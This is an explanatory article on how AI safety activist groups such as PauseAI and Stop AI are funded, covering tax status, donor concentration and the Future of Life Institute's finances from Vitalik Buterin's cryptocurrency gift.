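# Funding and independence of AI safety activist groups

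## The groups and the kinds of money they can take

AI safety activist groups campaign to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. They hold demonstrations, organise letters and calls to legislators, and in a few cases block the doors of AI companies. Their members mostly fear that a system more capable than any human could escape control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, before anyone knows how to make it safe. The present wave began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models. Two months later, a new Dutch group, PauseAI, took its name from the idea.

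Supporters of these groups often complain that rich donors who worry about AI refuse to fund protest, while critics often complain that rich donors are behind it. Judging either complaint takes some knowledge of the different organisations and of what money each may legally accept.

### Four organisations with similar names

A pause group is an organisation whose main demand is a halt to frontier AI development. A protest group relies on demonstrations or civil disobedience. PauseAI, the oldest of the four organisations described here, is both. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and staged its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Since February 2024 its legal body has been a foundation, Stichting PauseAI, which campaigners call PauseAI Global to distinguish it from the national groups. Meindertsma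 chairs its unpaid board, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. A small paid team under Maxime Fournes now runs it day to day.

*One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) summarises PauseAI's aim as a worldwide pause by international agreement. A new international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman one. Joseph Miller directs PauseAI UK, which began as a division of PauseAI Global and recently became a distinct legal entity within a federation of national chapters. The group lobbies and holds marches. More than 60 British politicians signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in August 2025, and in February 2026 it co-organised a march of about 300 people through London.

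PauseAI US is a separate organization from PauseAI, founded and run by Holly Elmore. It describes its work as protesting and lobbying. Miller calls it fully independent, with only informal collaboration between it and the other chapters. By September 2026, PauseAI had formally disendorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US, objecting to attacks on people's character, according to the statement quoted in the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Donations to one group do not fund the other, which is easy to miss because they share a name.

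Stop AI grew out of a dispute within PauseAI, where Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out", and in 2024 they launched their own group, which has since removed them both and now has five joint leaders. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that is smarter than humans across all domains) and the destruction of existing general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4, which goes well beyond PauseAI's demands. The group promises never to turn violent, and it lists barricading company entrances among its methods. Its other actions have included a monthly protest, a 30-day hunger strike and a subpoena served on OpenAI's chief executive while he was on stage, as KALW (2025) reported.

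All four groups are on the edge of a larger field. The Center for AI Safety, a US charity, spends donations on technical research, training new researchers and advising governments, according to its *Help us mitigate AI risks*. Miller says PauseAI UK generally leaves the drafting of treaty texts to research organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and gives money away. It says it raised little in 2025 and covered the gap between income and spending from funds that work as an endowment. PauseAI UK, by contrast, had enough money to operate for about three months when it appealed for funds in 2026.

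### Where the money comes from

Small gifts are the simplest income. PauseAI takes them by bank transfer and PayPal, and it also sells merchandise. On a $10 purchase from its store with an American card, the payment processor keeps 59 cents. Membership dues are also small, but they come in regularly, so a group can rely on them to hire staff. PauseAI France, the first chapter to support itself, has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff.

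Large gifts from individuals can far exceed all other funding. PauseAI US once ran an appeal on Manifund, a US charity whose website lets donors fund projects. The record PauseAI US keeps there shows twelve gifts totaling $100,000, including one of $90,000. The largest of the other eleven was $5,000, and most were $500 or less.

Foundation grants are harder to get. Foundations usually want a registered organisation with a track record and someone with time to write applications, and a new group has none of these. Elmore, who says of this system that "the rich get richer", has described starting as a lone organiser. She lived on gifts of roughly $400 to $10,000 from people who did not need a tax deduction, plus one grant made to her as an individual. Only then could she start the paperwork that would let foundations fund her organisation.

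Regranting and crowdfunding help groups that are stuck at this stage. In regranting, a donor gives money to an intermediary, often a single trusted person with a budget, who chooses the final recipients. Manifund hosts regranting programmes as well as ordinary crowdfunding, where it returns donors' pledges if a project misses its minimum. PauseAI Global does something similar to regranting on a small scale by passing donations on to volunteers as "microgrants". Until mid-2026 it also paid all of PauseAI UK's costs.

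The other arrangement is fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives donations for a project without charitable status and passes them on. Donors get the tax deduction because the gift legally goes to the sponsor, which must keep final control of the money. Manifund sponsored PauseAI US until the group had its own charitable status. PauseAI US later cut all ties over Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, who was convicted in the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

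### General support and restricted grants

Recipients can spend general support as they like, while a restricted grant pays for a named project. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* listing labels every grant from 2017 to 2020 "General Support", in amounts between $100,000 and $250,000. (Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) PauseAI US has sought restricted money, asking donors for $10,000 to buy two years of software for organising calls to legislators.

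The money for the software doesn't threaten the group's independence, because the group chose the project itself and then looked for funders. Restricted funding threatens independence when the funder chooses the project. A group that can raise money for conferences but not for marches will, after a few years, employ conference organisers, even if no one ever orders it to stop marching. Restricted money also tends to exclude rent, bookkeeping and the director's salary, so a group with plenty of project grants can still be close to insolvency. PauseAI UK's appeal was for these core costs.

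Many grants fall somewhere between the two. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended $200,000 to raise public awareness and build community engagement, with emphasis on the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." PauseAI US would presumably say something like that anyway, so the condition looks easy to meet. Still, the funder wrote its own message into the grant's purpose, and that message does not contain the word "pause". The summary is too short to show how tightly the grant binds its recipient.

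### What each legal form allows

The first organisers began the early discussion *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI* by noting that a campaign needs a legal body before it can receive funds. Its choice of body then determines who can afford to give.

Most American charities are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after a section of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, but the charity must stay out of elections and limit its lobbying. PauseAI US chose a fixed ceiling on lobbying, known as the 501(h) election. A charity under this rule may spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of annual expenditure on lobbying, with lower rates above that. Only a quarter of the allowance may go on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising post for PauseAI US, gives a projected yearly budget of $440,000, which would allow $88,000 for lobbying,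 including up to $22,000 for these public appeals. The $22,000 limit is tight for an organisation built around grassroots lobbying, but a demonstration for a pause in general, with no specific legislation in view, does not normally count as lobbying.

A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby for its cause without limit and do some electoral work, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. Elmore therefore set out to create both PauseAI US as a 501(c)(3) and a PauseAI US Action Fund as a 501(c)(4). She warned that the process could take more than a year and a half.

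Private foundations pay a penalty tax on grants they earmark for lobbying, but they may give general support to a public charity that lobbies within its legal limit. General support is therefore the main lawful way for foundation money to help fund lobbying by a group like PauseAI US.

The Dutch foundation has ANBI tax status, which makes gifts to it deductible for Dutch taxpayers. This status requires the foundation to serve the public interest, not aim at profit, and publish certain information. The policy plan that PauseAI publishes to meet these conditions lists protests among the foundation's activities. Americans who give directly to the foundation get no US tax deduction.

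PauseAI UK has chosen not to be a registered charity because it engages in political activity. In English law a charity may campaign in support of a charitable purpose but may not exist for a political one, and changing the law counts as a political purpose. Groups with other purposes can register, and the Charity Commission's *Safe AI London Ltd* entry lists advancing education in AI safety as that charity's first object. Without charity status, PauseAI UK misses out on Gift Aid, under which the state adds 25p to each pound that a taxpayer gives to a charity. With Gift Aid, £80,000 in gifts would cover its budget of about £100,000. In return, the group can exist solely to seek an AI pause, and it avoids the disclosure duties that charities have.

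### One donor, three gifts

An American who itemises her deductions and pays tax at 35 per cent saves about $3,500 in tax by giving $10,000 to PauseAI US, the charity, so the gift costs her about $6,500. The group may spend part of the money on lobbying, up to its ceiling, but she loses the deduction if she earmarks the gift for lobbying.

If she wants all of it to go on lobbying, she has to give to a 501(c)(4) such as the Action Fund, and a $10,000 gift costs her the full $10,000. For the $6,500 it cost her to give the charity $10,000, she could give the Action Fund only $6,500.

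On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, sat down in front of it and refused to move to the public pavement a few feet away. A jury later convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespass, interfering with a business and two other offences, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. She was the first member to stand trial in the city, though police had arrested several since 2024, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stop AI's published proposal mentions no tax status, and the group would struggle to get tax-exempt status. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service refused exemption under both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) to an antiwar organisation whose main activity was sponsoring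 demonstrations at which it urged people to break local ordinances. A donor can still give to Stop AI, but she cannot deduct the gift, and she will have great difficulty sending money she has already placed in a foundation or another charitable account.

So tax law encourages large, planned donations to education rather than blockades, regardless of what donors think of the tactics. Donors who don't care about deductions aren't affected, but they tend to give less. The law also gives PauseAI US another reason to reject law-breaking, although Elmore attributed the split with Stop AI's founders to a disagreement over tactics.

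### Two senses of independence

When Elmore advertises her group's "independence from both the AGI companies and Open Philanthropy", she means that it takes no money from them. This doesn't describe the group's relationship with the donors it does have, for which two other meanings of independence matter more.

Independence can mean freedom from donors' instructions, so that nobody who pays can dictate what the group demands, whom it criticises or which tactics it uses. It can also mean freedom from reliance on any single donor, so that the group would survive if its biggest backer left. A group can have either without the other. The Manifund appeal brought PauseAI US general funds with no published conditions, but one person gave nine-tenths of the money. A group living on twenty restricted grants could lose any one of them and carry on, but it would need a funder's approval for nearly everything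 it did.

Reliance on one donor can also have the same effect as an instruction, even if the donor never gives one, when a director avoids anything that might upset whoever pays the salaries. This is hard to observe from outside, though the reliance itself is easy to see. For example, PauseAI Global had paid all of PauseAI UK's bills, and when it announced that it could do so only until the end of June 2026, Miller had no money to keep operating after that date.

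## What pause and protest groups raise and from whom

Pause and protest groups raise small sums, and most of the money comes from very few donors. PauseAI Global seems to have received about €715,000 since 2023. PauseAI US had revenue of about $288,000 in 2024, and PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. In late 2024 one man supplied about nine-tenths of the money in two fundraising rounds, one for PauseAI Global and one for PauseAI US. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute was the largest known donor to both groups.

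None of the groups' own figures comes from audited accounts. Some appear in tax filings or on third-party websites, while others come only from what a group tells its supporters.

### PauseAI Global in 2024

Individual donors provided about 80 per cent of PauseAI Global's funding in 2024, according to *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, PauseAI's appeal on Manifund. The group then had about 2,000 members and 100 registered volunteers. It was also applying for grants, including one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

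The appeal asked for €42,000, enough to pay 20 local organisers €2,100 each for a year. Greg Colbourn, a wealthy supporter, gave $90,000, of which $85,500 reached the project after Manifund's 5 per cent fee. The next largest gift was $5,000, and the others listed on Manifund range from $10 to $900. PauseAI withdrew $93,574 in all, 91 per cent of it from Colbourn. Without him the round would have raised about $8,000, enough for three organisers.

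Colbourn described his gift as general support. It would fill the stipend fund first, and PauseAI could use the rest to hire staff, such as a social media director. He wanted a global moratorium on developing human-level and superhuman AI, and he was disappointed that the big AI safety funders still put most of their money into technical research. He wrote that "there's no point being rich when the world ends" and urged other people worth seven figures or more to give similar amounts.

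### The Future of Life Institute's grant

Foundation money overtook individual gifts the following year. According to a republished copy of its funding page, PauseAI Global received €422,961 from the Future of Life Institute in 2025, or 59 per cent of the roughly €715,000 it had received from all donors since 2023. Colbourn's $85,500 was worth about €81,000 when he gave it, so he and the Institute together probably supplied about 70 per cent of the total.

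The €422,961 figure for the Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI comes from PauseAI, and the Institute's publications on its 2025 grants do not confirm it. *2025 Grants* does not mention the grant, but it describes only a selection of that year's grants to institutions. The Institute's *Financial Statements*, which an independent auditor approved in June 2026, give a total of $26.7 million in grants to charities for 2025 without naming the recipients. PauseAI's grant would be less than 2 per cent of that total, so it could be included. PauseAI has little reason to invent the figure, since the Institute could easily contradict a false claim.

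PauseAI Global received the grant as it was becoming an organisation with paid staff. Late in 2024 it had no full-time employees, according to Elmore, and its founder, Joep Meindertsma, still ran most of it alongside a for-profit company. By early 2026 Maxime Fournes was its chief executive, and it had hired directors for organising and communications as well as several country organisers. The Institute's money presumably paid for much of this.

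The new staff made the group more dependent on large grants, because it now has to pay salaries even in a bad year of fundraising, which a network of volunteers could survive. PauseAI says it needs at least $300,000 a year to keep its executive team. Donors other than the Institute gave €292,000, which averages about €95,000 (roughly $110,000) a year, a little over a third of that minimum.

### Two totals that do not match

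PauseAI Global has also told potential donors that all its work between 2023 and mid-2026 cost less than $600,000. At $1.15 to the euro, €715,000 is about $820,000, so the two figures cannot both be the amount it received.

They are compatible if the group spent under $600,000 and still had the remainder in the bank. But in June 2026 PauseAI said its money would last only four more months. At $300,000 a year, four months cost $100,000, which leaves about $120,000 unexplained. The group may have been spending well above its minimum by then. It may have left out money it passed on to national chapters, or the copy of the funding page may include gifts that arrived after June.

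The choice of total changes the estimate of how much PauseAI depends on the Institute. The Institute's grant was worth about $486,000 at the same exchange rate, which is 59 per cent of the total in the donor list but 81 per cent of $600,000. The lower percentage is the better estimate because the grant and the total come from the same list, whereas the $600,000 is a round number from a fundraising appeal and probably describes spending.

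PauseAI's first bookkeeping year runs from the foundation's creation on 13 February 2024 to 31 December 2025, and it has promised an annual report by 30 June 2026. The foundation's legal page, which already includes a policy plan for 2026, announces this report but does not contain it. The report will cover more than 22 months, so unless PauseAI breaks the figures down by year, readers will not be able to separate 2024, when individuals paid for most of the work, from 2025, when the Institute did. The report also need not be audited, because Dutch law exempts small organisations.

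PauseAI directs potential donors to its funding page to see who gave how much. Few charities publish donors' names beside the amounts. Readers can use the page to check whether the group has a dominant backer.

### Stipends and microgrants

PauseAI Global spends part of its income on volunteer stipends of €2,100 a year for an average of eight hours' work a week. That comes to about €5 an hour, roughly a third of the Dutch minimum wage, and the stipend also has to cover the volunteer's travel, flyers and event costs. When PauseAI set up the scheme, €2,100 was the most a Dutch organisation could pay a volunteer tax-free in a year. PauseAI does not offer stipends to American citizens or residents, because PauseAI US manages volunteers there.

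The 2024 scheme required each funded organiser to hold at least six events a year. At least three had to aim at influencing people outside the group, such as a protest, a flyering session or a letter-writing workshop. In its appeal, PauseAI said organisers might lose initiative if it controlled them too tightly, and some might misrepresent AI risks and damage the cause if it vetted them too loosely. Foundations face the same choice when they decide how closely to supervise PauseAI.

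PauseAI's stipend scheme has stayed small. In December 2025 the group set out to raise €21,000 for at least ten stipends to last through 2026, half the number it had sought to fund in 2024. Larger donors promised to match other donations until Christmas. PauseAI argued that €175 a month could enable a volunteer with a few spare hours at weekends to become able to lead a chapter.

PauseAI's microgrants pay for single projects instead of regular work. They are typically under €2,000 and can cover hiring a venue, making a video, running a survey or setting up a new organisation. The organising director and the chief executive decide who gets them, and PauseAI promises an answer within a month. A volunteer who is awarded a grant signs a letter setting out the purpose, amount, deliverables and timetable, usually receives the money in advance, and must report within a month of finishing. Anyone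 who does not deliver cannot get a second grant.

Volunteers who take these payments depend indirectly on PauseAI Global's donors. The payments are too small for many people to live on, so losing them would slow the volunteers' work more than it would threaten their livelihoods. A loss of funding would affect the foundation's salaried staff more.

### The October 2026 deadline

PauseAI Global told potential donors in June 2026 that it would run out of money in October. It had new staff and more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. It described a professional fundraiser as a way to ensure that it was never again one grant away from closing.

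One reader asked how PauseAI was explaining this to volunteers and chapter organisers, who would want to know whether its central staff would still be there in six months. Fournes replied that publishing the deadline was a way of being open with them, though he did not want to worry people more than the situation warranted. He had just heard of a "significant donation" that should fund the group for another two months. If the money still looked likely to run out, the group would go back to being run by volunteers.

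The donation, another large one, would move the deadline from October to about December 2026. Fournes did not name the donor or the amount, but the group's minimum budget for two months was $50,000, so the gift was probably at least that large.

PauseAI was still recruiting in mid-September. After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about AI, a post on Fournes's page on the forum LessWrong urged readers to spend the next few days contacting journalists and politicians. It also advised them to volunteer for existing organisations, which it described as "capacity constrained". The group was therefore short of money when it believed political attention to its cause had peaked.

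A short runway can harm a group before its money runs out. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that underfunded groups can develop a "scarcity mindset" and hold back when they could have acted ambitiously. Vael Gates founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control, and so writes from both experience and sympathy. The effect is plausible for PauseAI Global, because a director with four months of money cannot safely offer a year's contract. It is unknown how many plans the group dropped for this reason.

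Fournes had reasons to describe the shortage in two ways, because donors respond to urgency but volunteers may leave an organisation they expect to close. His reply does not look dishonest, since he gave both groups the same date on the same page. But a deadline in a fundraising appeal is an estimate that one more gift can change, so October 2026 is not a fixed closing date.

### PauseAI US

PauseAI US grew out of Elmore's work as a lone organiser living on small gifts. By late 2024 it had three full-time employees: Elmore; Felix De Simone, who lobbied in Washington and ran letter-writing workshops; and Lee Green, whom Elmore had just hired to run operations. It had raised less than it expected and had only enough money to last until the end of the year.

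PauseAI US therefore appealed on Manifund for enough to operate until mid-2025, which it put at $150,000. Its projected budget for a full year had three parts:

| Item | Projected annual cost |
|---|---|
| Salaries | $260,000 |
| Events | $7,500 to $15,000 |
| Operating costs, such as bookkeeping, software and insurance | $24,000 |
| Total | $291,500 to $299,000 |

Salaries made up almost nine-tenths of the total. For the first half of 2025, PauseAI US planned a protest every quarter, monthly flyering, a monthly social event and at least two lobbying events, all on an events budget of a few thousand dollars. Protests cost little once someone is free to organise them. Donors therefore mainly pay for staff, and losing a donor puts staff jobs at risk before it threatens the protests.

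The round raised $100,000, which was two-thirds of what the group needed and about four months of its budget. Colbourn gave $90,000 of that. The other $10,000 alone would have covered about twelve days.

Colbourn gave one bitcoin through Manifund. If he had sold the coin himself, he would have owed British capital gains tax on its increase in value, and he estimated that avoiding the tax let him give about 32 per cent more. The figure fits the 24 per cent rate that higher earners then paid. If nearly all the coin's value was gain, selling it for $90,000 would have left him about $68,000 after tax, and $90,000 is 32 per cent more than that. The tax saving increased the group's income by about $22,000, more than twice what all the other donors in the round gave together.

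Some smaller donors gave partly because of other people's support. One of them, who posted as Jason, increased his contribution to PauseAI US after it did better than any other group working on extinction risks in a donor vote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. At that point the group did not have enough votes to receive any prize money. Jason thought the vote showed broad support, which complemented the large gifts from a few people.

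### What the tax return adds

PauseAI US reported revenue of $288,319 for 2024 on its Form 990, the public return that American charities file each year with the Internal Revenue Service. Officers sign the form under penalty of perjury, so it is stronger evidence than a fundraising page, but no one outside the organisation has to check the accounts first. California, where PauseAI US is based, requires audits only of charities with revenue of $2 million or more. With an extension, the group can file its 2025 return as late as November 2026.

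An intermediary can also hide a donor in public filings. Grantable, a website that compiles grants from tax returns, lists one grant to PauseAI US, which was $100,000 in 2024 from Manifold for Charity, the legal name of Manifund. Colbourn does not appear because he legally gave his money to Manifund, which was then the group's fiscal sponsor. Someone who looked only at tax filings would conclude that a small technology charity was PauseAI US's main backer. The real donor is publicly known because Manifund publishes the gifts it handles and Colbourn wrote about his own.

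If PauseAI US counted the Manifund money in its 2024 revenue, as the date of the grant suggests, Colbourn supplied about 31 per cent of the year's income. The remaining $188,000 or so came from donors not named in the filings. American public charities must report their large donors to the tax authority but do not have to disclose them to the public.

The Future of Life Institute became a major donor later. On 12 May 2026 it published a recommended grant of $200,000 to PauseAI US, which would cover 45 per cent of the group's projected annual budget of $440,000. That budget is about 50 per cent larger than the group's planned 2025 budget, so PauseAI US, like PauseAI Global, has taken on costs that small donors alone have not covered before.

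### The British and French chapters

PauseAI Global was due to stop paying PauseAI UK's bills at the end of June 2026, so Miller had to replace the whole £100,000 a year. His appeal first brought in about £5,000 from individuals, enough for roughly eighteen days. It is unclear whether PauseAI UK found the rest. PauseAI Global could not have helped for long, because it expected to run out of money itself four months after the June cutoff.

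One large gift to the federation came through British organising. In June 2025 PauseAI UK ran the first PauseCon, a training conference for volunteers, in London. It inspired Didier Coeurnelle, who then proposed and paid for a second conference in Brussels in February 2026. About 80 people from 15 countries came for the training, and the final day was a public event in the European Parliament. The cost is not public. A donor who proposes and pays for an event has considerable influence over what the organisation does that month, but Coeurnelle was also a PauseAI volunteer, and PauseAI already wanted to hold such conferences.

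PauseAI France supports itself, but dues from its hundred or so paying members cannot cover its costs unless the dues are high. A hundred people paying €10 a month would bring in €12,000 a year, less than one full-time salary at the French minimum wage. Since PauseAI France pays its own staff, it probably also relies on donations or on a few members who pay much more.

It also relied on a large amount of unpaid work that does not appear in any account. Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years, worked full-time for PauseAI without pay for two years, mostly building the French chapter. Even at a modest salary, his work would have cost more than several years of €10 dues from a hundred members. Other chapters have similar help. In Germany, for example, a full-time volunteer travels to new cities to help local groups hold their first events. The federation's income therefore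 understates the resources behind it, and people who can afford to work unpaid are among its most important donors.

PauseAI France is more secure than the British chapter in one respect, because if a hundred people each pay a small part of the budget, losing any one of them makes little difference. Members could still leave together after a scandal or a change of policy, but the chapter's leaders would then have to answer to their own members rather than to a distant grantmaker.

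### Stop AI

Stop AI's funding is harder to examine. The group does not appear to be tax-exempt, and American organisations without tax exemption do not file a public Form 990, so researchers have to rely on what its leaders or donors choose to disclose. This alone is not a reason to suspect a hidden backer.

Even the available overviews of the field rely on the groups' own descriptions. In a 2026 survey of grassroots AI safety organisations, most of the groups wrote their own entries. Gates and an anonymous co-author, who assembled the survey, warn in its introduction that nobody has independently verified the claims.

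### How much depends on one donor

The table below shows the largest donor's share of each group's income, a simple measure of how concentrated its funding is, where it can be calculated. For PauseAI US in 2026, the share is the grant divided by the projected budget, because the year's income is not yet known.

| Group and period | Income | Spending | Largest known donor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
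| PauseAI Global, 2024 stipend round | $93,574 | Stipends of €2,100 a year, then new staff | Greg Colbourn, $85,500 (91%) | Manifund's transaction list |
| PauseAI Global, 2023 to mid-2026 | About €715,000 | Under $600,000 | Future of Life Institute, €422,961 (59%) | Self-reported |
| PauseAI US, 2024 | $288,319 | No figure | Greg Colbourn, $90,000 (about 31%) | Unaudited tax return; Manifund |
| PauseAI US, 2026 | $200,000 grant; total unknown | $440,000 projected | Future of Life Institute, $200,000 (45% of budget) | Future of Life Institute; the group's own budget |
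| PauseAI UK, to June 2026 | About £100,000 a year | About £100,000 a year | PauseAI Global (100%) | Self-reported |
| PauseAI France, 2026 | Dues from over 100 members; total unknown | Own payroll; total unknown | Unknown | Self-reported |

These percentages don't all carry the same risk, because a donor has more influence over a group that expects to ask for more money soon than over one with a large gift in the bank. Colbourn's gifts were general support, and once he had paid them, his only hold over either group was the hope that he might give again. PauseAI UK, by contrast, needed its donor every month. PauseAI Global also had reason to please its main donor in mid-2026, when it had four months of funding left and most of its past money had come from the Future of Life Institute.

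The table also shows that PauseAI Global and PauseAI US have the same two largest known donors, even though they are separate organisations on bad terms. Colbourn gave each of them $90,000 before fees, and the Future of Life Institute later became the largest known backer of both. The groups have competed for smaller donors too. In late 2024 Michael Dickens, who had limited money and wanted to support both, asked Elmore which to choose. She recommended her own group and admitted she was biased. She explained that PauseAI Global wanted to pay stipends to volunteers, while she preferred to hire employees to coordinate volunteers in protests and lobbying.

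Dickens would have preferred to give to a single organisation that could spend the money wherever it was most useful. Having two organisations gives donors a choice of strategy and leadership, and one can continue if the other collapses, but it offers much less protection against losing a common donor. If the Future of Life Institute stopped funding campaigns for a pause, both groups would lose their largest known source of money at once, and PauseAI Global would have less to spend on new chapters.

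The Future of Life Institute says that one donor gave 99 per cent of its revenue in 2025. Part of PauseAI UK's budget before July 2026 therefore probably came from that donor, through the Institute and then PauseAI Global.

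## The Future of Life Institute as a backer

The Future of Life Institute is the largest known backer of both PauseAI Global and PauseAI US, and nearly all its wealth comes from one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a very large amount of a joke cryptocurrency he had not asked for. Five years later he publicly objected to the political campaigns it funded with his gift, but had no power to stop them.

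### From research grants to a windfall

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, both physicists, have helped run the institute since it began in 2014. Elon Musk provided the first money for what the institute describes as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. He donated $10 million in 2015, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. The institute awarded $7 million to researchers that year, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $1,186,000 to reduce AI risk, more than its later general support grants combined.

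Musk probably paid in instalments. The tax returns that ProPublica, an American news organisation, republishes show no more than $3.3 million of contributions in any year before 2021. By 2020 the institute was small again, and that year it received $482,000, spent slightly less and reported no salaries.

Buterin's gift came about by accident. The creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent half of all the coins to his digital wallet so that they could advertise the connection. The price soared, and his holding was soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin expected a crash and rushed to sell what he could, as he described in a post on X on 13 March 2026. CoinDesk reported the story the next day, in an article that MEXC republished as *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*. He gave $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends charities, then split the remaining coins between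 the Indian Covid fund CryptoRelief and the Future of Life Institute.

### Why the gift has several values

Accounts of the gift differ by more than $150 million because they use its value at different times. The higher figure is the coins' market value when the institute received them, the value at which American charities report gifts of property. The institute's 2021 tax return, as summarised by Intellispect, lists $665,882,523 in non-cash contributions. The institute's spokesman gave Politico almost exactly this figure in March 2024, in an article reposted as *AI apocalypse* (2024). The institute's EU filing put the gift at €603 million, which is the same sum at about $1.10 to the euro, roughly the exchange rate when the institute filed in 2023.

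Nobody could have sold so many coins at that price, because when one holder sells a large share of a thinly traded currency, each sale lowers the price of the next. The institute lost $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021. If that loss came entirely from the coins, the institute received about $542 million for them. Buterin says it cashed out roughly $500 million, which is probably the same sum rounded.

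The gift's value then fell again. According to its *Statements of Financial Position*, the Future of Life Institute lost $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, when shares and cryptocurrencies both fell sharply. That left the institute with about $391 million from the gift to spend, well below either of the usual figures.

| Measure of the gift | Amount |
|---|---|
| What Buterin expected the institute to raise | $10 million to $25 million |
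| Market value on receipt | $665.9 million |
| After losses on sales in 2021 | About $542 million |
| What the institute cashed out, according to Buterin | Roughly $500 million |
| After investment losses in 2022 | About $391 million |

Buterin underestimated the proceeds because so few people traded Shiba Inu, while estimates based on the market price were too high. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reported an estimate of $1.2 billion for his gift to the Indian fund. According to Buterin, that fund eventually raised about as much as the institute did, which was less than half the estimate.

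### Where the money is now

The institute no longer holds most of the money in its own name. In 2022 it paid $372.7 million to other charities, about 38 times what it gave away in 2023. Its spokesman told Politico that the "vast majority" of Buterin's gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets. He called this routine for nonprofits with large resources. In a donor-advised fund, a sponsoring charity legally owns the money, and the donor recommends how to invest it and who should receive it. The institute had already sent $10 million in 2021 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of such funds.

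This makes the institute's tax returns easy to misread. Its 2024 return reports $21.1 million in contributions and only $6.3 million in total assets at the end of the year, but most of the contributions were probably its own money coming back rather than gifts from a new donor. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* puts its 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000, and the institute says it covered the gap between income and spending from its endowment. The single donor behind 99 per cent of its 2025 revenue is probably also a fund that holds Buterin's gift.

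Grants can be indirect in the same way. The institute tells applicants that it may pay them through one of its donor-advised funds. The sponsoring charity would then report the grant under its own name, just as the filings on PauseAI US named Manifund instead of Colbourn. A grant's absence from the institute's tax return is therefore weak evidence that the institute did not make it.

The institute describes its reserves as "funds functioning as an endowment". Accountants use this phrase for money that a board has chosen to invest for the long term but can still spend. In a true endowment, the donor forbids spending the original sum. Buterin set no such limit, and the 2021 tax return lists all of the institute's $537 million in net assets as free of donor restrictions.

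### Spending in 2024 and 2025

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million, about 2.7 times as much as in 2024. The 2025 figures are audited and come from the current version of its *Finances*. The 2024 amounts below are the institute's approximate, unaudited percentages multiplied by its rounded total of $17 million.

| Category | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | $8.3 million (49%) | $26.7 million (58%) |
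| Contract and professional fees | $2.2 million (13%) | $6.5 million (14%) |
| Media and outreach | $1.9 million (11%) | $5.8 million (13%) |
| Personnel | $3.4 million (20%) | $5.0 million (11%) |
| Events and travel | $0.9 million (5%) | $1.7 million (4%) |
| Office and other | $0.3 million (2%) | $0.5 million (1%) |
| Total | $17 million | $46.2 million |

Grants and media spending both roughly tripled, while staff costs rose by about half. The institute grew mainly by paying outsiders, which is easier to reverse than hiring.

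The institute also spends far more on its own publicity than on pause groups. Its 2025 budget for media and outreach was $5.8 million, enough to fund PauseAI Global's executive team for nineteen years at that group's minimum of $300,000 a year. The institute's known grants to PauseAI Global and PauseAI US total about $690,000, roughly an eighth of that budget.

The institute will probably exhaust its endowment if it keeps spending at the 2025 rate. Foundations that want to last indefinitely often spend about 5 per cent of their assets a year. Five per cent of the $372.7 million that the institute moved out in 2022 is $18.6 million. The institute spent close to that in 2024, but in 2025 it spent more than 12 per cent of the 2022 sum. If all the money moved out in 2022 went into managed funds and earned nothing, about $290 million would remain after three years' spending, enough for a little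 over six more years at the 2025 rate. Investment gains would make the money last longer, perhaps much longer.

In its 2025 call for campaign proposals, the institute predicted that systems able to outpace humans "at virtually every task" would arrive within five years. If that is right, it makes sense for the institute to spend fast rather than save for the 2040s. But pause groups should not assume that the institute, their largest backer, can keep giving at this rate for long.

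### Paying for public campaigns

In early 2025, the Future of Life Institute took applications for its main programme for campaigners, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, which offered up to $5 million in grants of $100,000 to $500,000 each. The grants were for projects that educate particular groups of people about AI or organise the general public. The institute invited proposals for large-scale demonstrations about AI threats and lawmakers' inaction, if applicants had clear plans and reasons to expect success.

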